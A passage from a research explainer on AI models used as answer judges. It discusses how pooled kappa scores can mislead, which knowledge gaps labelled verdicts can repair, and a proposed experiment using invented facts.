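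An overall score hides these differences. Without a reference, GPT-4o's overall kappa was 0.48, higher than on either group alone. When Phi-4 wrote its own reference, its overall kappa rose from 0.27 to 0.47, although its kappa within each group barely changed. As with AUROC, pooling easy and hard questions can raise a judge's score because it can tell which questions are hard.

### Which factual deficits labels can repair

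Judgment training can help when a model has learned a fact but doesn't use it in its verdict. After training on facts unrelated to the test, Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked answers better than the model did, and part of the gain from Kapoor and colleagues' adapters came from using the content of the answers. In both experiments, about 1,000 labelled questions or answers were enough to get most of the benefit. Labels can also teach a judge how strict to be and where to set its cut-off between right and wrong.

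Labels about other facts can't help a model judge a fact it has never learned. For example, learning that an answer about one lottery draw is incorrect doesn't help it judge an answer about the next draw. A label on the fact in question helps only with that fact, and a developer who has to collect a label for every fact could just give the judge the answers. To judge facts it hasn't learned, the model needs more training text, a search tool or a reference answer. Missing knowledge is probably why the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge gained so little on academic subjects and PhD-level science.

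When a fact has changed, the usefulness of labels depends on what the model has already learned. If it gives the current answer when asked, labels might teach it to recall that answer and compare before accepting an older one. If it lacks information about which answer is current, it needs a statement that the old one no longer holds.

Davidson and colleagues' invented facts would allow a direct test. Researchers could state 100 of the 150 facts in training and omit the other 50, then train the model on verdicts about half of the stated facts and test it on the other half and the omitted facts. Any improvement on the stated facts without verdicts would have to come from better use of what the model had learned. A gain on the omitted facts would mean that the wrong answers contained surface cues.
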